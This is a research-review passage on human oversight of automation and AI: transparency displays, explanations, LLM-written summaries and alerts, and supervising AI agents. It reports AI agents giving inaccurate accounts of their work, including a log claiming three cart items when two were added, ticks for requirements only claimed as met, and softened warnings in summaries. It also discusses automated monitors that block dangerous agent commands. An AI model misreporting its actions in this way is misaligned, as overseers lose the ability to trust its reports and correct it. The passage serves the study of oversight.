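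More detailed confidence displays do not necessarily help people catch wrong advice. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Shading each word by its uncertainty made people agree with the model more. Showing uncertainty for each step of the argument made them search the web and open the linked sources less, perhaps because they treated reading the scores as a form of checking. None of the displays, including a single score for the whole answer, reliably improved accuracy. Each display used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so the study cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the method.

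The experiment by Poelitz and colleagues comes closest to remote supervision. Their 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place, without seeing the board. The participants then decided whether to accept the AI's choice, which was right 36% of the time. The AI's messages differed between groups.

| What participants saw | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
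|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong choices and on no right ones | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

Expressions of doubt worked almost as well as seeing the board when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to place them, which no working system can do. When the model's own uncertainty triggered them, 13 of the 42 expressions of doubt appeared on correct choices, and participants accepted those choices 49% of the time instead of 87%. Participants also accepted slightly more of the wrong choices shown without doubt, perhaps because they took its absence as reassurance, though that difference could be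 due to chance.

The exact description required no confidence estimate. It reduced acceptance of wrong choices by 21 points without reducing acceptance of right ones, because participants could compare the piece with what the person had asked for. A delivery robot could similarly report "crossing Mill Lane behind the white van" instead of "proceeding as instructed". An operator who had meant a different crossing would see the mistake, even if the software's confidence was 98%.

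## Do explanations make operators better at judging advice, or only readier to accept it?

The message "crossing Mill Lane behind the white van" describes what a robot is about to do but not why. An explanation might add that the lights are green and that the software has found no cyclists. An operator who can see a cyclist would then know that the software had missed one, but the explanation might just make the advice more convincing to an operator who isn't looking at the street.

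Two research traditions have tested this question. Human factors researchers study transparency, which means showing operators what the automation is going to do, why, and the predicted outcome. The software in their experiments usually follows known rules, so the display can show the software's actual calculation. Explainable AI researchers study models that are trained on data and are too complex for anyone to follow. The explanations of these models are usually approximations produced after the model makes its prediction, and they can be incomplete or misleading.

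### Three levels of transparency

Many transparency experiments use the SAT model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model sorts the information a display can give about software into three levels. The table applies these levels to an aid that recommends a route for a drone.

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed action | Drone 2 has 80% battery. Goal: search the harbour before dark. Proposed route: along the river. |
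| 2 | Reasoning and the constraints considered | The hill route is shorter, but rain there would slow the drone. |
| 3 | Predicted outcome and its uncertainty | Arrival in 14 minutes with 35% battery left. Fog could add four minutes. |

Suppose the police have closed the airspace over one of the river bridges, but the software doesn't have that information. An operator who has heard about the closure might catch the mistake at level 1 by looking at the route. At level 2, the operator could also notice that the constraints include rain but no closure. Level 3 helps little, because the software calculated the 14 minutes without the closure, and the precise figure may make the plan look more reliable than it is.

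Chen and colleagues borrowed the three levels from Endsley's model of situation awareness, but they don't think every display needs all of them. They suggest that showing the proposed action and the predicted outcome may be enough in an urgent situation. In the drone example, that would remove the level most likely to reveal what the software had left out.

Chen and colleagues also do not expect transparency to raise trust. If it reveals that the software is unreliable, trust should fall. They want operators to accept more right advice and reject more wrong advice. They list a further outcome, in which the operator rightly rejects a plan but replaces it with another bad one. This could happen to a real operator who rejects the river route and then has to find a better one. Most experiments cannot produce this outcome, because when there are only two plans, rejecting the wrong one selects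 the right one.

### Do operators catch more wrong advice?

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known favourable result. Participants sent uncrewed vehicles on missions while software recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the first choice was wrong in three of every eight. The lowest level showed only the plan, the middle level added the software's reasoning, and the highest also showed sources of uncertainty, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

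*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that participants accepted right advice about 76% of the time with the basic plan, 87% when the reasoning was added and 89% when the uncertainty was added as well. Accepting right advice more often does not by itself show better judgement, but Mercado and colleagues also scored how well participants rejected wrong advice, and report that performance improved with transparency while response time and workload did not increase. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations at each level, so the rejection rates are much coarser than the acceptance rates.

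The kind of mistake the software made probably helped participants judge its advice. It was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report, and participants received such messages too. They could compare the reasons on the screen with something they already knew, like the drone operator who has heard about the closed airspace.

Bhaskara and others found the opposite in 2021, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. With more transparency, participants rejected wrong advice less often, became more inclined to agree, and were worse at telling right advice from wrong. Other experiments fall in between. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested transparency on people choosing vehicles under time pressure. It made them better at telling right advice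 from wrong (d′), but mostly because they accepted more right advice, and it also made them more inclined to agree. An earlier experiment by Tatasciore and others and the later one with confidence labels had the same result.

Gegoff and others (2023) found that the effect of transparency depends on how reliable people think the aid is. They told participants the aid's reliability before each block of missions. When reliability was low, more transparency helped participants accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. When reliability was high, transparency did not stop them from following wrong advice, perhaps because they no longer examined the aid's reasoning closely.

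Reviews of this research are fairly positive. One covered 17 controlled experiments and found an overall trend towards better situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people responded to the software's proposals or supervised it. It did not draw the same conclusion for people who only monitored the software, and results varied with the task and with how well the information fitted into the main display. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and others as part of the evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down. But people can become more accurate by accepting more right advice, refusing more wrong advice, or both, and an average across experiments can hide which of these happened.

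Adding detail to an explanation does not always help operators. Bhaskara describes experiments by Julia Wright and others in which software recommended changing a convoy's route. One version gave the reason, "dense fog", and another added that the fog report was an hour old. Adding the age did not improve decisions and seemed to create ambiguity, presumably because participants could not tell whether the fog had cleared. Data age is still worth showing when a link may have failed, but an operator who sees an old report also needs a way to get a newer one.

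### Does transparency improve situation awareness?

The SAT model is named after situation awareness, but only one of the five studies Bhaskara reviewed measured it. In that study, Anthony Selkowitz and others had participants monitor an autonomous vehicle that accompanied soldiers on foot. Participants answered SAGAT questions better when the display showed the vehicle's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed uncertainty.

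*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), an earlier experiment with the same kind of vehicle, found no significant difference in awareness between three groups of students, 45 in all. One group saw the vehicle's status, another saw its status and reasoning, and the third saw both along with predictions and uncertainty. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The abstract overstates the results by saying that the research demonstrates the displays' potential to improve soldiers' awareness.

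The US Army has since tested transparency on professional pilots, although in a simple computer task. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 Army aviators respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on target and manage fuel, all at once. Software could take over any of the four jobs when its estimate of the pilot's workload rose too high, and hand them back when the estimate fell too low. In half the sessions, a panel showed the estimate and the thresholds. The study also varied whether the software suggested each handover or imposed it.

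Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced both comprehension and projection. They recommend leaving it out by default in demanding operations. However, the averages in their table do not match their conclusion.

| | No panel, imposed handover | No panel, suggested handover | Panel, imposed handover | Panel, suggested handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (SAGAT, 0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
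| Projection (SAGAT, 0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload, as rated by pilots (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Comprehension was lower with the panel, mainly when the software imposed handovers, but projection was far higher. The pilots' own workload ratings hardly changed. Multitasking efficiency was far higher with the panel, yet the researchers cite this measure as their strongest evidence that the panel increased workload. (They reversed its sign so that higher numbers meant more workload; the table above undoes the reversal.) Either the printed averages or the written conclusions must be wrong, so the study is weak evidence that transparency harms operators.

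The results on handovers are more consistent, since comprehension was higher with suggested handovers whether or not the panel was there. Some of this may be memory rather than understanding, because one of the sample questions asked which jobs had been automated, and pilots who had flicked the switch themselves would easily remember that. Pilots also looked less at the automated fuel task when handovers were voluntary, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-calibrated trust. But the researchers had set the software to score only about 80% on that task, so the pilots may equally have been complacent.

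### Explanations of machine-learning predictions

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and others tested explanations on three tasks, including the law school admission test described earlier. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Participants did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. The highlighted words in the hotel-review experiment did not help people resist wrong advice either.

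A more recent experiment, reported by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to find out why. In it, 200 people recruited online judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own, without getting any feedback. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI's estimate up or down. The model was 98% accurate on ordinary data, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was right only half the time.

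Over twelve cars, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one an average of 0.6 times and a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the AI's advice made their answers less accurate overall.

Matschak and colleagues then used questionnaires to trace how explanations might affect these switches. They found links in opposite directions between how clear people found the AI's reasoning and how often they switched to wrong advice:

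- Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the result, those who found it clearer switched to wrong advice less often (−0.255).
- People who found it clearer also tended to trust its competence more, and this went with more switches to wrong advice (0.211).
- They also tended to hold the AI more responsible, which again went with more of these switches (0.217).

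Together the three links come to 0.173, so people who found the AI clearer followed more of its wrong advice overall. The overall link with switches to right advice was almost the same, at 0.174. Matschak and colleagues describe a paradox in which transparency encourages reliance without helping people correct their own mistakes, but a simpler reading is that people who found the AI clear were readier to change their answers in either direction, much as in Bansal's experiment.

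It is less certain that explanations caused any of this. The researchers randomized who received explanations, but not how clear people found them. The correlation between receiving explanations and switching to wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a group of 200. Participants also rated the AI after finishing all twelve cars, so those who had often followed it may have rated it higher for that reason.

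Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias in work with AI, and their conclusions are similar to Bansal's. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often do not make decisions more accurate, and that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust when they are too technical or too simple.

### Is readiness to accept advice a problem?

People can make better decisions simply by accepting more advice, without becoming any better at judging it. Suppose there are two options, the aid is right in a share p of cases, and an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice alike by x percentage points. The number of right decisions in every 100 then changes by:

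change = p·x − (1 − p)·x = (2p − 1)·x

If x is 6, an operator makes three more correct decisions per 100 with an aid that is right 75% of the time, and 5.4 more with one that is right 95% of the time. The AI that judged car prices was right half the time, so the gain with it is zero. The same change in behaviour can therefore look useful in one experiment and useless in another, depending on how often the software is wrong.

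The higher hit rates in the favourable transparency results are a real benefit if operators had been rejecting a good aid too often, but they do not help operators catch wrong advice, such as a "go" that sends a robot in front of a van. When a wrong "go" does far more harm than a needless wait, accepting all of the aid's advice is worthwhile only if the aid is right more often than the threshold worked out for confidence labels.

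### Explanations have to make checking cheaper

Some researchers think that explanations fail because reading them is rarely worth the effort. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and others argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the drawbacks of accepting it. In their five studies, an AI helped a total of 731 participants find the exit of a maze. People over-relied less on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to use, and when they could earn more for being right.

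Solving a large maze takes a long time, but if the AI draws its route, a person can check it by following the line to see whether it goes through a wall. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue more generally that explanations help people do better than either they or the AI would alone only to the extent that the explanations make the AI's answer easier to verify, and that most do not.

Suppose the aid in the drone example picks the wrong one of two routes in 10 of every 100 missions, a wrong route wastes five minutes, and checking never leads the operator to reject good advice. In the table, the operator's average loss is the time spent checking plus the time wasted on wrong routes.

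| What the operator does | Time per mission | Wrong routes missed per 100 missions | Average loss if a wrong route wastes 5 minutes | Average loss if it wastes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the advice unchecked | 0 s | 10 | 30 s | 90 s |
| Works out the route from scratch | 60 s | 0 | 60 s | 60 s |
| Compares a short list of constraints with the map | 10 s | 2 | 16 s | 28 s |
| Reads a long explanation | 40 s | 2 | 46 s | 58 s |
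| Looks at a chart that seldom reveals mistakes | 10 s | 9 | 37 s | 91 s |

When a wrong route wastes five minutes, an operator with no explanation does best to accept the advice unchecked. The short list makes checking worthwhile because the operator can catch most mistakes in ten seconds. The long explanation would let the operator catch just as many, but it takes too long to be worth reading. The chart is quick to read but also not worth looking at. When a wrong route wastes 15 minutes, using the long explanation is only slightly better than planning the route from scratch.

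In general, a check is better than blind acceptance when:

time to check < error rate × share of errors the check catches × cost of an error

For the short list, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.8 × 300 = 24 seconds. If an update cuts the aid's error rate from 0.1 to 0.01, the limit falls to 2.4 seconds, and a ten-second check takes more time than it saves on average. This fits the finding by Gegoff and others that transparency helped people refuse wrong advice from an unreliable aid but not from a reliable one. Improving the software can therefore lead operators to stop reading a good explanation.

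The argument explains why many explanations have no effect, but it doesn't explain as well why some make performance worse. If people ignored an explanation because it wasn't worth reading, they should do as well as they would without it. But participants in Bhaskara's 2021 experiment did worse with explanations than without them. People may treat a detailed display as a sign of competent software even if they barely read it, as the questionnaires of Matschak and colleagues suggest. Reading the explanation may also take up time that the operator would otherwise spend on a better check, such as looking at the road to see whether it is clear.

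The argument also assumes that operators know roughly how often the aid fails and how much a check will reveal. They often can't know how much an explanation will reveal until they have read it. An operator who has read fifty useless explanations may stop reading them before reaching the one that would have exposed a mistake.

### Why do the results differ?

What participants had to know is a more promising explanation than the format of the task, because both traditions have tested people on choices between two options. In the drone tasks, the researchers gave participants the rules for a good choice, such as how much fuel and travel time mattered, so participants could check the software's reasoning against those rules. In the car-pricing task, someone who saw that mileage lowered the estimate could not tell whether it lowered it enough without knowing a good deal about car prices. Participants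 rated the difficulty of that task at 5.8 out of 7 on average.

Time pressure does not fit the pattern either. People judging cars spent more than a minute on each, yet the explanations they saw brought no clear benefit. In the experiment with confidence labels, students had at most 25 seconds to choose vehicles, and transparency still made them better at telling right advice from wrong. These experiments differed in many other ways, so they cannot rule out an effect of time pressure. An operator with a queue of requests will presumably read less of any explanation.

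The most important factor seems to be whether operators can see the software's mistakes. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, participants had outside information that could contradict the software. The exact descriptions in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues helped for a similar reason. In other experiments on a software agent, people rejected its recommendations more often when they had more information about the surroundings, regardless of how much of its reasoning they saw. For a remote operator, the camera feed and the map may therefore matter as much as the explanation.

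But making mistakes visible did not help students refuse wrong advice in the experiment with confidence labels, perhaps because the sign of a mistake was often a missing symbol, and people generally find a missing item harder to spot than a wrong one. The drone operator has the same difficulty with a list of constraints that omits closed airspace. A line reading "airspace closures: none found" might work better, because an operator who knew about the bridge would see a plainly false statement.

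## What changes when AI writes the summaries and alerts an operator reads?

A line such as "airspace closures: none found" has a fixed place on the display, so if the software fails to fill it in, the operator sees a blank. A prose summary has no such places, so it still looks complete when a language model leaves an event out.

A gauge continuously shows one quantity, and an ordinary alarm sounds at a preset threshold. A model that writes summaries or alerts selects which events to mention, interprets them and chooses the words, and it may do so differently the next time it gets the same data. Students in Skitka's flight task often missed events that their aid failed to announce, even with accurate gauges on the same screen, and an operator who reads only a summary has no gauges to check.

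### One log, four failures

Suppose a delivery robot's log for one trip has five entries.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | Right wheel slipped. Robot stopped for 40 seconds, then continued. |
| 14:06 | Obstacle detector restarted. No detection for 9 seconds while moving. |
| 14:11 | Bumper touched a pedestrian on Mill Lane. Pedestrian walked on. |
| 14:15 | Battery at 12%. Return to depot needs 15%. |
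| 14:18 | Customer reports that the lid sticks. |

A model summarizes this as: "Delivery completed. The main issue is a sticking lid. The robot also paused briefly because of ice and touched a pedestrian on Mill Lane. Its battery is getting low." The summary is short and readable, but it fails in four ways.

| Failure | What happened to the entry | Could the operator tell from the summary alone? |
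|---|---|---|
| Dropped event | The detector restart is missing. | No. |
| Invented cause | The log gives no reason for the wheel slip, and the model added ice. | Only by knowing something that contradicts it, such as that the day is warm. |
| Softened warning | "Cannot get back to the depot" became "getting low". | No, though the lack of a number is a reason to look. |
| Wrong priority | The lid comes before the pedestrian. | Yes, because both events are in the text. |

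The operator can reliably detect only the wrong priority, and that depends on how the rest is worded. If the model had described the contact as "passed close to a pedestrian", putting the lid first would have seemed less odd.

The event that the summary omits probably matters most. If a robot's obstacle detector failed five minutes before the robot touched somebody, the robot may need to come off the street, but an operator who reads the summary has no reason to connect the two events.

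### A model that looks out for hazards at sea

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested AI-generated alerts for people who supervise ships from shore. Ordinary collision-avoidance software uses positions and speeds, so it cannot recognize that a blue and white flag means divers may be in the water. The researchers used vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text. Each model received one camera picture with up to 15 numbered paths drawn on the water. It generated a description of the scene, the reason it mattered and a recommended action, each in at most 15 words, and then selected a path or the option to keep the boat where it was.

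The researchers first tried 21 models and settings on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a fire, a diver's flag, a person in the water and a sign with instructions. They had used AI to edit fires and signs into pictures. Another language model scored each description from 0 to 1 against a written account of the hazard. The best average score was 0.87, at about 30 seconds per picture, while one model reached 0.83 in under six seconds.

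These averages combine very different scores for different hazards. The best score was 0.99 for fires and 0.62 for diver's flags, which were small and easy to confuse with buoys. Newer models may well do better on flags, but some of these models gave sensible general advice, such as "slow down" or "keep clear", without having recognised the flag. One small model scored 0.08 for identifying the hazard in the flag scenes and 0.59 for its recommended action. A supervisor reading such an alert could easily agree with the advice and never learn that there were divers.

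Choosing a path was harder for the models than describing the scene. In 68% of scenes, the best model picked a path that most human raters found acceptable, while a rule that always kept the boat where it was did so in 45%.

Christensen and colleagues then had five people take over a real five-metre ferry from a control station on shore. Three had never driven a boat, and the other two had boating experience but had never driven one remotely. The researchers asked them to imagine being in charge of several ferries and did not tell them that the hazard would be a diver's flag on a blue buoy. A researcher triggered the alert by hand, the model spent about 30 seconds choosing a path, and the boat began to follow it before the participant reached the controls.

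The participant saw a wide camera view with an alert banner and the model's text on the upper screen, and a map with the boat's path and the hazard area on the lower one. All five worked out what the hazard was, at least to some extent, and brought the boat safely to a dock. Their comments show gaps at each level of situation awareness:

- Perception: participants were often unsure when the system had first detected the hazard. The map showed this, but people watching the camera view overlooked it.
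- Comprehension: several did not fully understand whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion, or what it was trying to achieve.
- Projection: they wanted the boat's predicted path and a continuously tracked hazard in the camera view, so that they could judge whether the boat would keep clear.

Participants also found the text too long to read while they had to act, and some ignored it. They thought the system was more useful than no guidance, but none of them faced the hazard without it. The researchers had picked a model that was good at recognising diver's flags, so the trial shows some of what people misunderstand when a generated alert is right, but not what happens when it is wrong or missing.

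Their design could fail to raise an alert. In a separate test, a model described each camera picture in one sentence, and software raised an alert if that sentence was unusual compared with descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes. The software caught all ten artificial hazards in the test, but it would have nothing unusual to detect if the sentence left out the flag. It also raised alerts for about 4% of ordinary pictures. At one picture every one or two seconds, that is a false alarm roughly every 25 to 50 seconds, although the false alarms would probably come in clusters because successive pictures look alike.

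### Summaries in hospitals and security centres

Doctors in emergency departments write a handoff note when they pass a patient to a hospital ward. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 1,600 patients to compare AI-written notes with doctors' own. The AI's notes scored 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness, and the doctors' notes scored 4.36. For patient safety, the scores were 4.06 and 4.50. The evaluators found no critical safety risks in the AI's notes.

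That is a fairly good result for the text, but it does not show how the text affects the reader. A doctor who receives the note might notice that information is missing and ask for it, or might treat the patient without it. Later studies have similar designs. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) checked summaries of 100 emergency visits for inaccurate and invented statements. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) had emergency physicians rate one-sentence summaries of 99 visits without knowing whether an AI or a doctor had written them. Blinding makes the ratings fairer, but raters who have the full record can spot omissions that an ordinary reader cannot.

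Security analysts face a problem much like the robot operator's. They watch an organisation's computers for attacks and receive far more alerts than they can investigate, most of them false. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports that, in a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, summaries written entirely by a language model often left out critical details or introduced errors. When analysts wrote the summaries with the model, they saved effort and the text became more consistent.

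Researchers have reported time savings more precisely than missed events. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a literature survey, lists one system that cut investigation time by 37% and another that cut report-writing time by 58%. It also lists a trial of Microsoft's security assistant that found gains in both speed and accuracy, but notes that the vendor evaluated its own product and that the trial was not blinded. Faster investigation is valuable only if analysts do not miss more attacks, so researchers need to include some events that the summary omits and count how many of them analysts find.

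Analysts in live centres seem to use language models cautiously. The same survey describes 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% concerned what a computer command does, and analysts mostly used the answers to make sense of an incident rather than to decide how to respond. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 practitioners described how, as they delegate more, their main worry shifts from false positives with conventional alarms to attacks they will miss by over-relying on language models.

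None of these studies took place in a power plant, an air traffic control centre or an emergency dispatch room. Operators there often have less time than a security analyst writing a report, so neither the savings nor the error rates apply directly to their work.

### Checking what an AI agent did

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, such as by browsing websites or changing files. Its user is often also its overseer, and may see a plan before the agent starts, a log while it works, requests for approval before some actions, and a summary at the end. The model that does the work usually writes most of this too, so its account can contain the same mistakes as the work.

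*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first study, participants saw every step along with summaries of groups of steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, the participant believed a log that listed three items as added to a shopping cart, though the cart contained two.

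The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the steps, a paragraph linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed whether the answer met each requirement and which assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Readers can learn very little from a flowchart of a sensible plan about whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

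For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and compared this design with the log alone. Participants who recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new design, about 40 seconds less than with the log alone. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new design and 35 with the log alone. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. But when they missed one, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the log alone. The researchers suspect that the difference came from the green ticks beside each requirement, which appeared even when the agent had only reported meeting it. With 12 participants the estimates are rough, but the higher confidence is worrying because a confident reviewer is less likely to look again.

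*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people look further when nothing appears wrong. In the laboratory study, 36 people with at least basic programming skills used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it contained a mistake that the check did not catch. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions.

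Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent more of that time not typing, presumably because they were reading and thinking. A log of clicks and keystrokes is therefore a poor measure of how well someone is supervising an agent.

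A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only for a short time. They fixed half of the hidden mistakes in tasks straight after a failed check. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an AI agent is demanding, because the overseer has to pursue their own goal while tracking the agent's plan, judging each step and foreseeing its consequences. The agent also produces text faster than anyone can review it and keeps asking for permission. People develop "approval fatigue", meaning they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

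In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues think this applies to agents too, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Somebody who no longer writes code gradually gets worse at judging it, and people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skill.

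There may also be a feedback loop. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review harder still. In the robot example, training would gradually favour "battery is getting low" over "cannot get back to the depot" if operators complained less about it.

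The claims about overload and fatigue have more support than the claim about lost skill. For lost skill, the paper relies on self-reports, research into other kinds of automation, and early studies such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence doesn't show that people who oversee agents get worse over months of work. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more experience of agents were no better or worse at fixing hidden mistakes. This is weak evidence against a decline, because the study had only 36 participants and compared different people instead of following each person over time. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and doesn't measure it.

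Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas an agent acts while the person is still trying to follow its plan. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but think no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session, so employers also have to change how they organise the work. In the third study of the browsing agent, a clearer display made people faster but did not reduce the number of mistakes they missed, which supports this view. A further objection is that better-trained agents will need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that the training depends on approval from the same tired people.

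### How often do people approve, interrupt and review?

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and that researchers know little about what people do at work. The companies that sell agents have more data. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

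Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a 97% approval rate does not by itself show over-reliance. To see how people respond to a harmful command, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers to work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which testers refused 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits approval fatigue well.

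An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the check had allowed, so using both would have caught 943. These figures do not show how often the check would block harmless commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at stake. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Responding in a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests to click "OK" do not make people behave safely, but noted that the check still let 11% of the commands through.

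Data from real sessions suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm.

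People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic suggests that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

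This interpretation is reasonable, but the number of interruptions does not show whether they came at the right moments. Someone who approves each action also has less need to interrupt. Of the interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical information or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The agent can also stop and ask a question, and on complex tasks Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it. These questions are AI-generated alerts too, but users may never learn about choices the agent made without asking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a test for other software that looks for these choices. The software must find important assumptions or departures from instructions that the agent did not bring to the user's attention, and point to evidence the user can check.

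### When is it sensible to read less?

Without a summary, many operators would leave much of the log unread. Suppose someone oversees 20 agents that each write 300 log lines an hour. At two seconds a line, reading one hour's 6,000 lines would take more than three hours. In one hour the operator can read 30% of them, and will miss about 70% of the important events if these are spread evenly through the log.

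A summary one tenth as long takes 20 minutes to read. If it includes 90% of the important events, the operator misses only 10%. In the remaining 40 minutes, they could read a fifth of the original lines and find about a fifth of the events the summary left out, reducing the share missed to 8%.

The calculation treats all important events alike, which makes the summary look better than it is. An operator who reads lines at random will miss serious and minor events at the same rate. A model leaves out whatever it doesn't classify as important, as with the diver's flags, and it may leave out the same kind of event every day. A summary that includes 90% of events could still be worse than random reading if the other 10% cause most of the harm.

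Reviewing fewer actions can be sensible for a similar reason. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, each takes five seconds to read, and the reader refuses 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Reading every request is then worthwhile only if a dangerous one would do damage equal to more than about 100 hours of work. If the reader refuses only 5%, the threshold rises to about 280 hours. Deleting a company's main database could easily do that much damage, but most commands could not. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

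Users' readiness to reject plans suggests that many already divide their attention in this way. A plan covers many later actions, and users know best what they wanted, so time spent reviewing it probably achieves more than the same time spent on single commands. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. And users who intend to step in when something looks wrong depend on the display to show the problem. In the coding study, the display did not show the hidden mistakes.

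## Do trained professionals over-rely less, and does over-reliance show up in real work?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or people recruited online, and many had learned the task only minutes earlier. People who run a ship or an air-defence battery have long training and know that a mistake can kill people, so they might check the automation more carefully. But they may also have seen it work correctly thousands of times, which might make them check it less.

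### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or enemy from the wing taper and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. In the last five test rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

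Participants gave a first answer in each round. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. In the rest, they received no advice and their first answer was final. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, described either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

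The paper reports several rates, which count different things.

| Measure | Rounds it covers | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
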